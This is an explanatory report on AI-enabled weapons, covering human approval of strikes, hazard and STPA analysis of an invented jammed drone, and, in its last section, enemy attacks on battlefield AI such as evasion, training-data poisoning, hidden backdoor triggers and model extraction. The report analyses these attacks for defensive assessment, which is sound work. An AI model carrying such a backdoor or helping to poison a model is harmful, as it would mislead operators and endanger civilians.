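# AI-Enabled Weapons: Analysing Their Operational Security and Keeping Humans in Control

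## What are AI-enabled weapons, and where do people decide?

An AI-enabled weapon system is a weapon, or the chain of sensors, software and people that directs it, in which at least one critical part depends on artificial intelligence. The definition covers both a small drone that can pick out a tank and dive on it with no one at the controls and a headquarters program that ranks buildings for an air force to bomb. A person approves every strike in some of these systems but only switches the weapon on in others.

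Headquarters software played a large part in the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to US officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, a program that merges data from many sources, to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. In a sworn declaration quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that US forces used AI to hit 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. If the figure is right, they hit an average of one target about every three minutes. Many teams work in parallel, so the average does not show how long anyone looked at a given target.

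*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that in an earlier exercise, a US Army corps using Maven did with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. It also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper's assurance, from March 2026, that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Much of the argument over these weapons is about how much a person really decides when software has done most of the work leading up to the decision.

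### One attack, step by step

US forces divide an attack on a target that appears at short notice into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain, according to *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a military reference guide from The Lightning Press. The US Department of Defense (2018) set out the steps in its joint targeting doctrine. In April 2026 it approved a revised doctrine that allows more use of AI in choosing targets, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Amoussou (2026) in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*.

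The chain can run quickly without AI. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) recounts an attack on 7 April 2003. At about 2 p.m. a report placed Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood, at 2:48 commanders re-routed a B-1 bomber, and by 3 p.m. the attack had left a large crater. It did not kill Saddam Hussein, whom US soldiers captured eight months later.

In an attack on a column of armoured vehicles moving behind a front line, for example, the column first appears as a few pixels in a satellite image or a drone's video feed. Recognition software can scan the footage and flag shapes that resemble vehicles. The case for AI is clearest here, because sensors collect far more than people can watch. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command often left information "on the floor" because it had too few analysts.

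Next, someone has to fix the column, which means establishing where the vehicles are, whether they are tanks or lorries, and whether they are enemy or friendly. Software can compare the image with radar and intercepted radio traffic and label the vehicles. The label is a guess, usually given with a confidence score. Tracking software then follows the vehicles from one image to the next, so that their position is still accurate when a weapon arrives.

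The actual decision comes at the "target" step, when a commander judges whether the column is a lawful target, which weapon to use, and what the strike might do to people nearby. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes reported or proposed uses of AI for nearly all of these judgements, including software that ranks targets, a chatbot that suggests munitions, and tools that improve estimates of harm to civilians.

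Then the weapon engages, and AI may steer it, keep it locked on a vehicle that swerves, or choose which vehicle to hit. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage, and software can compare images from before and after the strike. Annett and Giordano (2026) warn in *Losing the Loop* that if staff judge the result through the same data systems that informed the strike, they infer the outcome instead of observing it and can miss an error made at the start.

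The six steps leave out many human decisions. Blanchard and Bruun place the strike within a longer cycle, in which commanders set goals and staff draw up target lists before anyone launches a weapon. Designers also decide what kinds of object a weapon can recognise as a target.

### Who approves the strike

Decision-support systems find, rank or recommend targets or actions, and a person accepts or rejects the result. The weapon itself may contain no AI. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports that armed forces have used such software since the 1970s, though the early programs followed decision trees that people wrote by hand. The person decides using information that software has already filtered, and Annett and Giordano argue that the more ranking and filtering the software does, the closer that person comes to being a supervisor.

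Other weapons need a person's approval for each strike. The Pentagon calls them semi-autonomous, meaning they can attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Once the operator has chosen, the weapon may well guide itself to the target.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The definition in US Directive 3000.09, as quoted by DefenseScoop (2023), expressly includes supervised weapons, which an operator can override but which do not wait for the operator's approval. Other autonomous weapons operate with nobody able to stop them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, drawing on work by the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, focuses on how much time passes between a failure and a person correcting it. Being able to override a weapon is of little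 use if the attack ends before the operator can act.

Militaries were using all the systems below by late 2026. A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it has a target and then destroys itself in the attack. Outsiders know about Lavender mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts.

| System | What it does | Who approves a strike | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
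| Maven Smart System (US) | Merges sensor data, identifies targets, helps choose weapons | A person, using its output | Klare |
| Lavender (Israel) | Scores individuals from phone, messaging and social-media patterns | A person, using its output | Wood and colleagues |
| Gospel (Israel) | Locates buildings, tunnels and other structures to attack | A person, using its output | Wood and colleagues |
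| Switchblade 600 (US) | Loitering munition; can pursue a chosen target after losing its link | An operator, each time | Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* |
| Patriot in auto-fire mode (US) | Shoots down aircraft and missiles | Nobody; an operator supervises | Blanchard and Bruun |
| Harpy (Israel) | Finds and destroys enemy radars | Nobody after launch | Just Security |
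| V2U (Russia) | Loitering munition; reportedly selects and attacks targets without a radio link | Nobody after launch | Just Security |

The entries in the third column depend on how a weapon is used as well as on its hardware. Patriot also has a manual mode, in which the operator fires. The Altius, an American loitering munition, can carry out a whole mission by itself, and its maker, Anduril, markets it with an operator who only supervises. Yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on each target. Just Security concludes from such cases that a weapon's autonomy depends on a military's choices as much as on engineering. This also makes autonomy hard for outsiders to establish. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts took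 this to mean that the drones were used fully autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes.

### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers, officials and journalists usually sort these arrangements by whether a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. A human in the loop must act before the weapon attacks, one on the loop watches and can override it, and one out of the loop does neither. Roughly, semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, and supervised weapons have a human on the loop.

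In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should drop these terms. One problem is that it is unclear what the loop includes. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is in the loop if the loop means driving the car, but on the loop if it means only controlling speed and distance. Military cases are also ambiguous. If a pilot gives an unmanned escort aircraft a general order and the aircraft carries it out by itself, some would say the pilot is on the loop, but the former NATO secretary general Anders Fogh Rasmussen considers a person who gives only the initial order to be out of it.

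The more serious objection is that the labels set no standard for what the person does. The US Army's C-RAM system shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, usually with very little time before the gun fires hundreds of rounds. A former operator described the job as pressing a button to authorise firing, close to the limit of how fast humans can react. That operator is in the loop, but so is an officer who spends an hour with the footage, asks for a second source and turns the strike down. Judging either decision requires knowing how much time the person had, what information was available besides the machine's output, and whether they could realistically have said no.

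DiNapoli adds that talk of the loop draws attention to the last person in the chain and away from those who designed and tested the system. The paper's final objection, that the metaphor puts the machine at the centre with people around it, seems more rhetorical. DiNapoli would replace the labels with meaningful human control, a disputed standard that requires people to have real influence over a weapon's use of force and responsibility for it. The labels can legitimately record whether a weapon waits for approval, though they cannot show whether the approval was sound.

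### Written rules and learned models

Autonomy in weapons is much older than today's AI. Blanchard and Bruun point out that some people count landmines as autonomous weapons, and Harpy dates from the early 1990s. Aegis, the US Navy's ship-borne air defence system, and Patriot run on rules that engineers wrote in advance. One such rule might classify an object as a missile if it is approaching faster than a certain speed, on a certain path, and gives no friendly signal. Such rules can be wrong, and people have died because of them, but after an accident an engineer can trace which rule fired and why.

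Engineers train a machine-learning model on examples instead of writing rules for it. They give it many examples, such as images with the vehicles marked, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the marks. The trained model can handle cluttered scenes that no list of rules could. But engineers cannot read what it has learned from those numbers, or reliably predict how it will perform on scenes unlike the examples. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of Maven, whose image recognition had been trained mainly on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan. After Russia invaded Ukraine, US staff found it of little help there until they added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data.

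It is not obvious how many training examples are enough. The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace advertises an anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, whose algorithm was trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues observe that this is little more than nine hours of film at the cinema speed of 24 frames a second. The comparison is a bit harsh, as they partly concede, because well-chosen stills vary far more than consecutive frames. Still, a buyer can't tell from the total whether the frames include snow, smoke or a tank under netting.

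The change matters more because the places and targets are changing too. Sari (2026) notes that armed forces have so far used autonomous defences mostly against missiles and military aircraft, where civilians are largely absent, and that machine learning is likely to spread autonomous targeting to more kinds of target and place. A vehicle on a road outside a town is more likely to be carrying civilians than an object flying at a warship at twice the speed of sound.

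Learned models come in two broad types. A recognition model does one task. Given an image, it returns a label, such as "tank", and a score. Project Maven began with models of this type. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) explains that language models such as Claude or ChatGPT are general-purpose, and developers can adapt them to many jobs. They produce text, such as a summary of intelligence reports or a draft plan of attack. By the time of the Iran war, Maven reportedly also included a language model, Anthropic's Claude. A tester who has the right answers can count a recognition model's wrong labels, but a language model's error may be one false sentence in a fluent and otherwise accurate page.

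### A drone that may lose its link

The rest of this report uses one invented example. A commander sends a strike drone to search a fixed rectangular area for armoured vehicles. The drone carries a camera, a recognition model, a warhead and a radio. While the radio works, an operator watches the camera feed, with the model's labels drawn over it, and approves or rejects each attack. But the enemy is jamming the radio link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies.

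Before launch, the commander has to decide what the drone will do if the link drops. It can fly home, circle until the signal returns, or attack any object that the model labels an armoured vehicle with a high enough score. Under the last setting, the drone starts its flight as a semi-autonomous weapon and becomes an autonomous one once jamming cuts the link.

Some real products come close to the invented drone. Ukrainian firms sell "last mile" modules that complete an attack after the link has gone, and Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites reports that Ukraine's army uses loitering munitions that strike without human approval in the final stage. Completing an attack on a vehicle that an operator has already picked requires only modest autonomy. Searching for a new target requires more, and the boundary between the two can be unclear. Just Security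 gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. Under the US definitions, it is unclear whether the original approval covers a separate hunt for each tank. The invented drone is easier to classify because, after the link fails, nobody has chosen a particular vehicle. The commander has chosen only an area, a type of target and a score, and the rest depends on the model and what is in that area.

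Jamming is the best military argument for letting the drone continue without its operator, since otherwise the enemy can defeat it with a transmitter. But jamming also cuts off the one person who might have noticed a mistake. Americans for Responsible Innovation point out that the operational case for autonomy and the case against it rest on the same facts.

### Three sources of harm

The drone can do unintended harm because the system fails, even with no enemy involved. For example, the model might label a combine harvester under a tarpaulin as an armoured vehicle because its training data included no such example. An enemy can also cause harm by parking a decoy beside a farmhouse, or by sending the drone false position signals so that it searches the wrong area. Finally, people can rely on the system too much or too little. An operator who has approved thirty correct detections in a row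 might approve the next without looking. An operator who no longer trusts the labels might reject a correct one, and the tank it identified might go on to kill friendly soldiers.

The Pentagon has recognised all of these for years. Its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, as excerpted by the Federation of American Scientists, listed human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attack among the causes of failure. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the 2023 version has a similar list.

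Distinguishing the three matters because their remedies differ. Training the model on more pictures of harvesters will improve it but won't help a tired operator. Real incidents often involve more than one of the three, as when jamming cuts off an operator who would have caught the model's error. How they combine depends on the kind of system. Blanchard and Bruun note that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to an attack, while one from a decision-support system does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. The operator's habits therefore matter more while the drone's link holds, and the model matters more once the link drops. Even then, the commander who chose the setting is still relying on the system.

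In this report, operational security analysis means studying how a system can fail or be attacked in real use, and what harm could result. Armed forces also use "operational security", or OPSEC, to mean keeping plans and movements from the enemy. An OPSEC officer might worry that radio chatter will give away the drone's launch time, while an analyst studies what the drone does if it loses its link at the edge of its search rectangle and its recognition model gives a passing lorry a high score. Both have to consider whether an enemy could obtain the recognition model, because a copy would let the enemy test decoys against it at leisure.

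## How does accident analysis change when a weapon contains AI?

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system can cause unintended harm, with a rating and a remedy for each. Weapons engineers were doing this long before machine learning. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), commonly called MIL-STD-882E, sets out the American method. Its tables suit bolts, fuzes and conventional software. A recognition model disrupts nearly every step, but in different ways, so this section first shows how the method normally works.

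### The ordinary method

The standard defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to a mishap, meaning an unplanned event that ends in death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. Engineers look for hazards in the hardware, the software, the operators and the conditions of use. For the invented drone, one hazard might be that the link is down, the commander has allowed attacks without it, and a civilian lorry is in the search area. The mishap would be that the drone destroys the lorry.

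Engineers then rate severity on four levels, from "catastrophic" through "critical" and "marginal" to "negligible". "Catastrophic" covers any death, a permanent total disability, or a loss of $10 million or more, so the lorry case is catastrophic. "Critical" covers lesser harm, such as a permanent partial disability. Engineers also rate probability on five levels, then use a table to find the risk from the two ratings.

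| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Suppose that one flight in 500 ends with an attack on a civilian vehicle. Each drone has a single warhead, so it can attack only once. For one drone, such an attack is unlikely but possible, which fits the standard's description of "remote" and makes the risk Serious. But an army that flies 5,000 of these drones should expect about ten such attacks. The standard describes probability separately for whole fleets, and it classes an event that "will occur several times" in a fleet as "occasional", which makes the risk High. For a weapon that attacks only once, the fleet figure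 is more useful than the figure for a single drone.

Engineers can estimate how often a bolt shears from the record of similar bolts, but most programs serve one application and have no such record. The Department of Defense therefore classifies software by how much control it has over the hardware rather than by its probability of failure. In category 1, "autonomous", the software acts and nothing can reliably intervene in time to prevent harm. Category 2 is called "semi-autonomous", which is confusing because it includes software that acts by itself but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene. That is closer to a supervised weapon than to what the Pentagon's weapons directive calls semi-autonomous. In category 3, someone or something else has to complete the command, and the system must have redundant, independent ways of catching a fault. Category 4 software only informs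 lesser decisions, and category 5 software has no bearing on safety.

The drone is clearly in category 1 when its link is down. When the link is up, a cautious analyst would choose category 2. The operator completes the command, which suggests category 3, but the operator's only source of information is the drone's own labelled picture, which is hardly independent of the drone.

The category and the severity together determine how much checking the software needs. If the software could kill someone, then for categories 1 and 2 engineers have to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Category 3 software doesn't need the code analysis. A programme manager who skips the work on category 1 software can still go ahead, but has to record the risk as High and ask the responsible authority to accept it.

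Safeguards have a fixed order of preference. The first choice is to eliminate the hazard by design, for instance by removing the setting that lets the drone attack without its link. Next come changes that make the mishap less likely or less severe, such as a smaller warhead, and then devices that interrupt it, such as a lock that disarms the warhead outside the search area. Warnings rank fourth; an alarm on the operator's screen, for example, does nothing once the link is lost. Training and written procedures come last, and engineers should avoid relying on them alone for a hazard that could kill. Before the weapon goes near people, an official must accept the remaining risk, and the file supporting that decision records the weapon's exact configuration.

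### The current edition and its gap

The Pentagon has amended edition E once, through Change 1 of 27 September 2023, which Hales (2023) describes in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*. Change 1 defined civilian harm and added civilian-harm requirements to those that engineers must write into a weapon's specification. The action plan behind the change had called for safety reviews to consider features such as a pre-planned way of aborting a weapon after launch. Such a feature would matter a good deal to the drone, but the changes Hales lists do not mention it or AI.

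Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, confirms that 882E has no guidance on AI. The Air Force had drafted a successor, 882F, in January 2021, with a cover letter that called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking". In October 2024 a working group was still reviewing 62 gaps in 882E, and DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, described a possible 882F, with an 882G to follow. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists Change 1 of 882E as the most current version, and 882E was still in use in 2026, when a Department of the Air Force (2026) safety supplement dated 1 May cited it.

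The gap matters because, as DeLuca and Vega (2024) point out in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons relies on 882E. Some guidance exists elsewhere. For example, the Department of Defense's (2021) safety guide for unmanned systems has short sections on managing machine learning and setting bounds for autonomous functions.

### What learned systems do to each step

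Hazards are harder to identify when a weapon contains AI, because nobody can fully specify what a recognition model should do. Engineers can check code against a written rule, but no document could describe every way an armoured vehicle might look, so in practice the training images serve as the specification. Analysts normally find hazards by considering how a function might depart from its specification, so they lose their usual starting point. Software checks are also less useful, since a model's behaviour depends more on its learned numbers than on its code. Many of the causes that Green lists, drawing on work by Bonnie Johnson of the Naval Postgraduate School, are problems with the data, such as wrong labels, missing scenarios and too few rare cases.

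Checklists can fill part of the gap, though they contain only what somebody has already thought of. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) collects 565 questions about the risks of autonomous systems, drawn from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. One group of questions concerns missions that last so long, or range so far, that the assessment made before launch no longer holds. In the drone's case, an analyst would want to know how soon after launch a family could drive into the search area.

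The probability rating suffers most from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Under the standard, measured rates are preferable to verbal descriptions if the data are representative. Suppose testers fly the drone over a desert range and it mislabels one civilian vehicle in 1,000. In a farming district at harvest time the rate might be one in 20, and the desert tests would not reveal the increase. The rating therefore depends on place and season as well as on the weapon. Analysts should rate each set of conditions separately and give no rating to conditions outside the operating envelope, the range in which testers have shown that the system works.

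Opacity also makes it hard for engineers to confirm that a remedy worked. They might retrain the model on pictures of combine harvesters and find that it no longer labels harvesters as tanks. The model may have learned what a harvester looks like, or it may equally have learned that large objects in stubble fields are harmless. Either version could pass the same test on harvesters, but the second would cause the drone to miss a real tank in a stubble field.

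Requiring a minimum confidence score, say 95%, before the drone attacks would screen out uncertain labels but not confident errors. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes an experiment in which image-recognition networks identified static and wavy lines as animals and other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. The researchers made those images to fool the networks, so the result shows that a model can be highly confident and wrong, but not how often a drone would make such a mistake by chance.

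Every drone of the type also carries the same model, so one fault can make them all fail together. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and it can also defeat several safeguards at once. Suppose the model mistakes one civilian vehicle in 100 for a military one, and designers add a second check with the same error rate. If the errors are independent, both checks fail together once in 10,000 cases. If the second check is another network trained on the same pictures, both may misidentify the same vehicles, and the true figure could be close to one in 100 again. Conventional software can fail this way too. Scharre recounts that eight F-22 fighters on their first Pacific deployment lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line. The severity table gives one fatal wrong strike the same rating as five hundred, because its top category starts at a single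 death.

Updates undermine the final step, acceptance. An official might accept the risk of one configuration a month before engineers install a retrained model, which corrects some mistakes and may introduce others. The Department of Defense (2025) warns in a guidebook on evaluating AI-enabled systems that such rapid changes make it harder to generalise from any particular test. Edition E requires engineers to keep reviewing hazards when software changes, but the process lacks a rule for how much of the old evidence still applies after retraining. Meanwhile, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction the Pentagon issued under its newer name, took effect on 8 September 2026 and promotes reusing software to deliver capabilities faster. Reuse saves work but can carry one fault into several weapons.

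### Looking for unsafe commands

Traditional analysis often starts from a part that breaks. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which grew out of MIT engineer Nancy Leveson's work, starts from the commands that pass between people and machines. STPA can therefore find accidents in which every part works as designed.

*Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes the method as the US Army's aviation and missile safety office uses it. Analysts first decide which losses matter, and to whom; the Army's example includes noncombatants as well as commanders and aircrew. They then draw the control structure, a diagram showing who or what gives each command and what information comes back. For each command, they consider four ways harm could follow: the command is not given; it is given; it comes too early, too late or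 out of order; or it lasts too long or stops too soon. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe command and what could keep a sound command from taking effect.

The drone has three controllers: the commander, the operator and its own software. An STPA of it might include these entries.

| Controller | Command | Feedback | When it is unsafe | Possible cause | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
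| Commander | Allow attacks after link loss | Reports on who is in the area | The permission outlasts the facts behind it | Civilians enter after launch and the drone cannot receive new orders | The permission expires after a set time |
| Operator | Approve an attack | Camera picture with labels | The picture no longer matches the scene | Jamming delays the picture | The software blocks approvals of old pictures |
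| Operator | Call off an attack | Camera picture, link status | The order comes too late | The link drops just after approval | The drone turns away unless it keeps receiving the operator's signal |
| Drone's software | Attack without approval | Model's score, position | The object is a harvester | The training data contained none | A different type of sensor must confirm the target |
| Drone's software | Stop searching and fly home | Link status, fuel, position | The command never comes | The software counts jamming noise as a working link | The link counts as lost unless coded messages arrive |

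The method can find causes of accidents that a search for broken parts would miss. Suppose approval means "attack the vehicle at the centre of the picture", and jamming delays the picture by eight seconds. The operator sees a tank and approves, but by then the tank has driven on and a bus is at the centre, so the drone attacks the bus. The operator judged the picture correctly, the radio delivered it within its permitted delay, and the drone followed the command. The remedy is to tie each approval to a particular vehicle in a particular picture, and to reject the approval if the picture is too old.

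STPA also works fairly well when the model is opaque. An analyst doesn't need to know why the model might label a harvester as a tank, only that it might, and what would happen next. But STPA gives no probabilities, so analysts still have to put its results through the ratings in 882E. It also doesn't resolve conflicts between safety and military purpose, such as whether a jammed drone should turn away.

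The evidence for STPA is encouraging but limited. Mutuel reports that applying it to the Army's planned family of new aircraft revealed missing interfaces and produced new test cases, but does not compare the results with those of a conventional analysis. The outcome depends heavily on who takes part, and Mutuel calls for people from operations, maintenance, engineering and training. Mutuel concludes that existing analyses may suit some AI systems poorly and that STPA is only part of the answer. In 2024 the office expected to review only AI whose decisions a person can override, which would exclude the drone when its link is down.

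### How much damage before someone intervenes

Scharre's 2016 paper offers a way to count the repeated failures that the severity table leaves out, which is to estimate the damage a failing weapon could do before a person can correct it. That damage depends on the type of weapon and target, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long people take to notice the fault and act. Identical weapons are likely to share a flaw, so a military must add up the damage across every copy in operation.

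With one warhead, the invented drone can make at most one wrong strike, and 50 drones can make 50. A reusable version with a dozen small missiles is another matter. If it strikes every 2 minutes and its users need 20 minutes to notice a fault and stop it, it can make up to 10 wrong strikes. If 50 such drones have the same fault at the same time, the total is up to 500. In general:

*maximum wrong strikes = number of drones × the smaller of (missiles aboard) and (minutes to intervene ÷ minutes per strike)*

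This is a ceiling, because some drones may find no target or meet scenes that the model handles correctly. But 20 minutes is optimistic if jamming has cut every link, because nobody may then learn of the fault until the drones return or someone reports from the ground. In that case, the number of missiles aboard is the only limit. The formula also shows ways to reduce the harm without understanding the model. Making each drone return after two strikes lowers the ceiling from 500 to 100. Giving half the fleet a model with a genuinely different design and training might limit a fault to 250 strikes.

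If an operator must approve each strike and realises after the first that something is wrong, each drone makes one wrong strike instead of ten. Scharre argues that the operator may not prevent the first error but can stop the rest, provided they have enough information to judge and are not approving as a formality. An operator who accepts ten false labels in a row prevents none of the wrong strikes.

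A defender of autonomy could answer that people make mistakes too, and that software with a lower error rate would kill fewer people by accident. Scharre agrees that people are far from perfect. The disagreement is about whether the average error rate is the right measure. If 50 drones make ten strikes each with an error rate of 1%, and the errors are unrelated, about five of the 500 strikes go wrong in a typical operation. If instead a shared fault appears in one operation out of 100 and ruins all 500 strikes, the average is still five errors per operation, but the other 99 operations go perfectly. Someone who watched the first 50 operations would have about a 60% chance of seeing no errors.

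People's errors can also be linked, for example when a whole headquarters works from the same false report, so the contrast is one of degree. Scharre bases his argument on reasoning and on accidents with other automated systems. It predates most of the weapons it concerns and does not establish how often faults on this scale would occur. Still, when failure rates are unknown, his argument is more useful for comparing designs than a probability that nobody can justify.

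### Are such accidents inevitable?

Scharre thinks better design and testing can make these failures rarer but can't eliminate them. The idea comes from normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in the 1980s. The theory concerns systems that are both complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one event leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, not because they are frequent.

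*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) cites a 1979 false alarm in which US missile-warning computers reported a major Soviet attack. Data from a training tape had entered the system at the same time as a brief circuit failure at a ground station. The theory also explains why reorganising the staff may not help: one organisation can't fully have both central authority and local decision-making. Tightly coupled systems need central authority because mistakes spread fast, while complex systems need decisions by the people on the spot who understand the equipment.

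The drone could fail in this way. The jamming that cuts its link to the operator might also disturb its satellite navigation, so that it switches to attacking without approval just as it drifts out of its search area. A designer who considered each fault separately could miss what happens when they occur together. Loosening the coupling would help. If the drone had to circle for five minutes before it could attack without approval, the operator would have time to restore the link.

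Researchers who study high-reliability organisations reply that some institutions run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. Their main military examples are the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines. These organisations defer to experienced operators, study their failures, and shift authority between the centre and the front line as the situation demands, which avoids the supposed dilemma of having to choose between the two. Their low accident rates are compatible with normal accident theory, which predicts an eventual accident but gives no date by which it must happen. It is less clear whether the Navy's success would carry over to AI. A reactor crew learns how a slowly changing plant behaves, whereas the drone's operators might get a new model every month, and much of what they had learned about the old one's mistakes would no longer apply.

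Ding objects that both theories begin too late, when the system is already in service. One study of military aviation mishaps placed 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions in the concept stage. Contractors build much military software using the waterfall model, a fixed sequence of requirements, design, coding and testing in which users try the product near the end. According to Ding, this causes accidents in three ways: confusing screens and controls survive into service, developers never learn how soldiers will really use the system, and users report problems too late for an affordable redesign.

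The clearest example is a Patriot battery's failure to intercept a Scud missile that hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991 and killed 28 soldiers. The battery failed because of a software timing error that grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer that long without restarting it. Ding argues that this was not a normal accident, since people understood the cause, and that a better Army culture could not have prevented it. The first point is convincing, but the second is less so, because acting quickly on a known fault is what advocates of high-reliability organisations recommend.

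Ding tests the theory on three accidents, including the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003, and on one success, the software that helped run the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The developers of that software worked in short cycles with frequent feedback from users. These four cases can show that acquisition contributed to the outcomes, but not that it generally matters more than complexity or culture. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, explains that US procedure already calls for initial safety assurance before a weapon enters full engineering development, though a review at that stage can still miss what only a user would know.

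Short development cycles bring in users' knowledge sooner, but the evidence on which an official accepted one version applies less well to the next. This problem is smallest before the weapon enters service, when engineers can change the design without reopening any approval. The drone's operators should therefore see the menu of link-loss settings at that stage. They might point out that nobody changes a default under shellfire, in which case most flights will use the factory setting.

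## How are enemy attacks on the AI analysed and measured?

A hazard analysis estimates how often the drone will meet a scene that its model gets wrong, but an enemy can create such scenes on purpose. Suppose the model mistakes a pattern of light and shade for an armoured vehicle, and the drone meets that pattern by chance on one flight in 10,000. If the enemy learns of the mistake and can reproduce the pattern, the drone might meet it on every flight over a particular village. Failure rates from past flights are therefore a poor guide to how often the model will fail when an enemy chooses the conditions. Analysts of deliberate attacks start instead with what the enemy can reach and how much it knows.

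*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a vocabulary of attacks on AI for the US standards agency NIST. According to an OECD summary, it covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on models like the drone's. Evasion makes a trained model misread a scene. Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, and privacy attacks extract information about the model or its training data.

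### Along the pipeline

An enemy can attack the pipeline around an AI model as well as the model itself. The pipeline turns sensor recordings into training data, uses that data to train the model, and puts the model's labels on an operator's screen. Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel, manages a programme on attacks against battlefield AI at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He complained in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model and too little on the pipeline. Bastian's (2025) briefing for potential bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, marked eight points in the pipeline where an enemy could attack.

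The table below groups enemy attacks on the AI by stage. Most of the defences are of the kinds discussed in the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter on testing AI for the US Air Force.

| Stage | What an enemy might attempt | Kinds of defence |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Mislead the model with decoys or camouflage, or spoil later training data | Different types of sensor; training on deceptive scenes |
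| Sensors | Blind a sensor or give it false signals | Sensor protection; cross-checks between sensors |
| Links from sensors | Corrupt recordings on their way to storage | Encryption and authentication |
| Stored data | Break in and alter images or labels | Access control; records of where data came from |
| Training | Tamper with the model or with borrowed software | Vetting of code and data; tests on separate data |
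| Delivery to the drone | Alter or replace the model in transit | Checks that the installed model is the approved one |
| Use in the field | Set off hidden behaviour, corrupt the live feed, or probe the model to learn how it works | Monitoring during use; limits on queries; a safe fallback |

An enemy can poison the drone's model without breaking into a computer. If engineers retrain the model on footage from earlier flights, anyone who controls what the drone films also controls part of the next version's training data. The National Academies warn that camouflage and deception can do this even when cyber defences are strong.

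An intruder in the data store could target a model's performance in a single environment. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the programme's call for proposals, describes poisoning that makes a model perform badly in one environment while it still does well on test ranges. An official could approve such a model based on genuine test results.

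Backdoors are harder still to find. The enemy poisons the training data so that the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears, such as a particular marking on a vehicle. Testers can't try every possible trigger. The National Academies suggest monitoring the model with software during use, and want testers to stage a backdoor attack to see whether the software detects it. This helps if the attack degrades performance generally, but a backdoor that hid one column of tanks on one morning might not affect average performance at all.

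Privacy attacks mostly help an enemy prepare other attacks. By studying how a model responds to many inputs, an enemy can learn something about its training data and weak points, even with limited access. Limiting the number of queries slows an enemy working over a network, but not one who recovers a crashed drone with the model on board.

The best-known defence against evasion is adversarial training, in which engineers generate deceptive examples during training and teach the model to label them correctly. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on recognising targets in radar images, calls the method particularly effective but notes that it often needs a larger network, which takes more computing for every image. On a small drone, that could mean a heavier processor or slower labelling. The paper defines robustness as accuracy against one family of attacks that can alter the image only within a fixed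 limit. A good score under that definition does not show how well the model would withstand other attacks.

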